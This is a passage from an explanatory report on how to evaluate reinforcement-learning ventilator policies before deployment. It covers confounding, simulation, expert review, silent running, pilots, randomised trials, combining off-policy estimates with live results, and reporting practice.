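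A difference of this size can appear even if the advice has no effect. Suppose half of the patients are easy cases who average 20 ventilator-free days and half are difficult cases who average 10, whatever settings they receive. Doctors' choices resemble the policy's advice for 75% of the easy cases and 25% of the difficult ones. Patients whose treatment resembled the advice then average 17.5 days and the rest average 12.5, a difference of 5.0 days. Weighting removes this difference if the records show which cases are difficult, but otherwise leaves it unchanged. Lee, Aswani and Mahendra (2024) evaluated ventilation policies by matching similar patients, which also balances only what staff recorded. A second hospital would find a similar difference if its doctors also departed from the advice mainly in difficult cases.

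The other result is an FQE estimate, which favoured VentPilot over the doctors' recorded behaviour. It is in units of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the 5.0 days. It also has all the uncertainties of FQE described earlier, and it assumes that VentPilot's advice is always followed, although doctors can refuse it. If following all of the advice added three ventilator-free days and doctors accepted half of it, the gain might be 1.5 days. The gain would be zero if the whole benefit came from unusual settings that doctors always refused.

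VentAI, an earlier ventilation policy, also had favourable estimates. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reports an estimated return of 83.3 for VentAI, against 51.1 for clinicians, and 84.1 for VentAI in a second database. Azra Bihorac, who wrote the Nonalgorithmic article and whose group works on such methods, considers VentPilot promising enough to deserve clinical evaluation. Its developers also call for this evaluation.

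The table sets the possible next steps against the four premises of the deployment argument.

| Step | The bound holds as often as stated | The policy came before the test | Value captures the harm | Records are right and deployment is similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Tested in the simulated world | Tested in the simulated world | Tested for harms in the model | Untested |
| Expert review | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Tested only for visibly odd advice |
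| Silent running | Testable with enough matching patients | Ensured if the policy stays fixed | Untested | Tested for the data, not for reactions to advice |
| Supervised pilot | Untested | Ensured if the policy stays fixed | Tested for frequent harms | Tested on a small scale |
| Randomised trial | No longer needed, because the trial measures the effect directly | Ensured if the policy stays fixed | Tested for the outcomes measured | Tested for the hospitals taking part |

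### Simulation

The hospital can use a simulator to test its whole procedure as well as a single policy. It can generate 1,000 artificial data sets, train and select a policy on each, compute the lower bound, and then run the selected policy in the simulator to find its true value. If the bound exceeds the true value in 120 of the 1,000 cases, the error rate is about 12% instead of the intended 5%. This rate includes the effects of tuning and selection, which the hospital could not measure from a single data set. The result applies to real records only if the simulator reproduces their overlap and their faults.

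Simulators differ in how much information they add to the records. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo compared seven offline learning algorithms using a simulator built from intensive-care records. When a policy chooses a setting, the simulator finds similar recorded patients who received that setting and bases the probabilities of what happens next on what happened to them. If doctors rarely chose the setting for very sick patients, the nearest matches for such a patient may be much healthier. If FQE overrates a policy because of this gap in the records, the simulator could overrate it too.

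A digital twin is a computer model adjusted to match an individual patient. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used digital twins to check a ventilation policy learned offline. A twin based on known physiology can predict the response to a setting that no doctor tried, so it provides partly independent evidence. But it might represent oxygen levels well and still leave out infections or slow lung damage. The Nonalgorithmic article also describes a review of digital twins for mechanical circulatory support, in which Li and colleagues warn that testing a policy in the simulator used to train it is not independent confirmation.

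### Review by experts

Experts can check a policy for dangerous advice that the reward does not penalise. In *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja describe a policy for controlling blood glucose after heart surgery that went through several phases of human validation. Its recommendations were at least as safe, accurate and acceptable as those of experienced clinicians.

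Expert review provides useful evidence about individual recommendations, but a patient receives many. If experts review 300 randomly chosen recommendations and find none hazardous, the 95% upper bound on the hazardous share is about 1%. At that rate, if hazards were independent, 12% of patients with 13 decisions would receive at least one hazardous recommendation. It makes sense to review more of the cases where the policy and the doctors disagree, since a random sample may contain mostly routine cases where they agree.

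Experts also cannot see what would have happened to the patient if the advice had been followed. They may reject a good treatment because it is unfamiliar, or approve a familiar one that does harm over several days. A review therefore tests whether advice looks reasonable, not whether it improves survival.

Some developers turn clinical judgement into fixed limits. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, a study of ventilator settings for covid-19 patients in the Netherlands, blocked potentially hazardous actions. It also evaluated its models under different weightings of short-term gas exchange and final outcomes, which shows whether a policy looks good only under one choice of reward. If the hospital adds limits on actions after computing the bound, it has a new policy and needs a new bound. It can reuse the test records for this only if it follows the rules for repeated testing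 described earlier.

### Running the policy silently

In silent running, the software receives live data and stores its advice without showing it to the doctors. Theilen, Huhle and colleagues published the protocol for such a study in September 2026, in *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*. The study plans to include 530 patients in Germany, Spain and Poland. It follows retrospective work by the same project, including a learning method that Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *IntelliLung*. The policy uses conservative Q-learning (CQL) and was trained on 10,057 intensive-care stays from three public databases.

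For each patient, the researchers will measure the share of time that the doctors' settings fall within the policy's recommended range. They will do this separately for four settings, including the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs partly open between breaths. They expect to estimate the median agreement to within about 7 percentage points for oxygen and 2 for the pressure.

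The protocol sets no minimum level of agreement with the doctors. Theilen and colleagues do not treat the doctors' choices as correct answers, and they say complete agreement is neither expected nor necessarily desirable. A policy that always agreed with the doctors could not improve on them. The study is meant to test whether software developed on old records gives stable and plausible advice with live data.

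Running the software silently directly tests part of the premise about records. An old database may contain a laboratory result that arrived after the doctor had acted, whereas live software can use only what has already arrived. A silent run also exposes missing values that nobody has filled in by hand. In one of the three training databases, arterial oxygen saturation was available only 54% of the time.

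The new records also could not have influenced the policy, because they were made after the developers trained it on 22 April 2025. If the policy stays fixed, the hospital can use these records to compute a fresh lower bound, but the small number of records makes this difficult. With one matching patient in 1,000, as in the three-decision example, a study of 530 patients would have only a 41% chance of including any match.

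Silent running cannot show how patients would fare under the policy. After each disagreement, the doctors' treatment determines the patient's next condition, so the software is never tested on the conditions its own advice would have produced. The IntelliLung researchers also plan to compare mortality and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement. They describe this analysis as exploratory, which is appropriate because, as in the VentPilot comparison, patients in one group may have been easier to treat, and collecting the data prospectively does not reveal which patients those were.

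### A supervised pilot

In a pilot, doctors see the policy's advice for a small number of patients and can refuse it. This is the first step that tests how staff respond to the advice. For example, VentAI recommended changing ventilator settings more often than clinicians changed them, and staff might ignore advice that creates too much work.

A pilot can detect frequent serious harm, but not rare harm or a modest benefit. If a policy seriously injures 5% of patients, a pilot with 30 patients has a 79% chance of including at least one injury. If none of the 30 is injured, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is 9.5%.

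Supervision protects patients, but it can hide a fault in the policy. Suppose the policy gives dangerous advice for 10% of patients and the supervising doctors stop it nine times in ten, so that only 1% of patients are exposed. In routine use, busier doctors might stop it half the time, which would expose 5%. The hospital needs to record each time a doctor rejects the policy's advice, and why, because the number of injuries alone would make the policy look safer than it is.

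### A randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the policy's advice, so doctors' hidden reasons for a treatment cannot determine which group a patient joins. The trial also measures the effect of the whole system, including advice that doctors refuse. The researchers must compare the groups as assigned, because comparing only the patients whose doctors followed the advice would bring back the problem in the VentPilot study.

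If VentPilot's reported differences were real effects, a trial could detect them with few patients. Suppose ventilator-free days have a standard deviation of 10. With the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the required numbers are:

| True effect | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| 5.0 days | 63 |
| 3.1 days | 164 |
| 1.55 days, if doctors accept half the advice and the effect halves | 654 |
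| 1.0 day | 1,570 |

A trial that measures only one outcome can favour a new policy and still miss a serious harm. Many studies that measure ventilator-free days count a patient who dies as having zero. Suppose 20% of patients die under current practice and the survivors average 20 ventilator-free days, so the overall average is 16.0. If 24% die under a new policy and the survivors average 22, the overall average rises to 16.7, even though four more patients in every hundred die.

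For this reason, a trial should also report deaths and injuries separately. The trial planned in *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS*, which will test another kind of automated ventilator advice, includes 28-day mortality, pneumonia and lung injury from air pressure as separate secondary outcomes. It will also measure clinicians' workload.

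Researchers have completed trials of other automated treatments. HealthDay's *AI-Managed Oxygen Promotes More Stable Oxygen Levels In Patients* (2026) describes one in which 300 patients at four American hospitals received either automated or manually adjusted oxygen. Patients in the automated group spent 85% of their time in the target range, compared with 63% in the manual group. This is good evidence that the device controls oxygen levels, but a trial of this size would have little power to detect an improvement in survival or recovery unless it were large.

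### Comparing OPE forecasts with live results

A trial can also test OPE itself if the researchers publish their estimate from the records before the trial begins. Sabounchi and colleagues describe studies of reinforcement learning in intensive care as largely retrospective, so few policies have both an offline estimate and a prospective result to compare. HealthDay's account of the oxygen trial includes no offline estimate to compare with the result.

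Online platforms can more easily compare off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates with live results. Saito and colleagues could do so because the platform's owner was willing to run all three policies. Hospitals will also be able to check estimates only for policies they are willing to run, and they will run trials only of policies that already look safe. Accurate estimates for those policies would not show that OPE is accurate for unusual ones.

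One successful forecast is weak evidence about coverage, because a nominal 95% lower bound that actually holds only 80% of the time will still probably hold in a single trial. The bound would have to hold in 14 independent trials in a row before 80% coverage could be rejected at the 5% level.

### Spending a small number of live trials

When a hospital has several candidate policies, it could use OPE to decide which to try first and then update its estimates as results arrive. *Active Offline Policy Selection*, described earlier, does this, assuming that policies that choose similar actions have similar values.

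A simple way to combine the two sources is to weight each by its precision. For an OPE estimate m with standard error s, and an average return x̄ from n live patients whose individual returns have standard deviation σ, the combined estimate is

(m/s² + n x̄/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²)

If a hospital combines an off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimate with live results, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, the OPE estimate counts for as much as σ²/s² live patients, where σ is the standard deviation of patient outcomes and s is the standard error of the OPE estimate. With survival scored as +100, death as −100 and 21% mortality, σ is about 81, so an OPE estimate with a standard error of 7 counts for about 135 patients. If a fault in the records makes that estimate 20 points too high, the combined estimate is still 10 points too high on average after 135 patients have received the policy. The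 hospital can avoid this by using OPE only to choose the order of the trials and judging each policy by its live results alone.

Methods designed for games and robots often try uncertain candidates because one of them could be the best. In a hospital, the most uncertain policies are usually those furthest from current practice, and regret@k does not count the patients harmed during testing. If a hospital tried five policies on 50 patients each, and one raised mortality from 21% to 31%, that policy would cause five additional deaths on average. Its measured mortality would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the hospital might not recognise the problem even after treating all 50 patients.

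Time is another limit. If the choice of each patient's policy depends on the previous patient's 30-day outcome, treating 100 patients takes more than eight years. Treating patients in batches is faster, but more of them receive a bad policy before its results are known. Earlier measurements, such as blood oxygen, also help if they predict the outcomes that matter.

A hospital can restrict live trials to policies that pass a safety test on existing records, or to policies that mostly follow current practice. Both restrictions reduce the risk to patients but may exclude the best policy. Neither protects patients from a fault in the records that also affects the safety test.

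### What a study should report

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* recommends reporting performance for different numbers of live evaluations, because the best learning algorithm can depend on how many policies the user is able to try. For N candidates in order from the lowest value v₁ to the highest v_N, the expected value of the best of k random draws, with repeats allowed, is

Σᵢ vᵢ [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ]

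For the five candidates in the earlier ranking example, with values of 45, 40, 35, 30 and −20, this gives 26 for one draw and 37 for two. The doctors' value is 30, so the same set of policies looks worse than current practice with one trial and better with two. However, the second figure doesn't count the outcomes of the patients in the trials, and two draws have a 36% chance of including the harmful policy.

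For studies of recorded or silent use, researchers can follow STROBE, a general reporting guideline for observational studies, as the IntelliLung researchers will. Their protocol also specifies the main outcomes in advance, explains the sample size and adjusts the confidence level to account for measuring four settings. Such general guidance does not cover the choices specific to OPE, so readers also need to know how many policies the researchers compared, which hyperparameters they tried for both the learning algorithm and the estimator, and how much the bound changed under other reasonable settings. The Dutch covid-19 researchers, for instance, report that they chose their models by an exhaustive search over hyperparameters.

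A report should also identify the exact version of the policy. The IntelliLung protocol gives the training date and a public location for the source code. If the developers retrain the policy, results from the earlier version would not show that the new one is safe.
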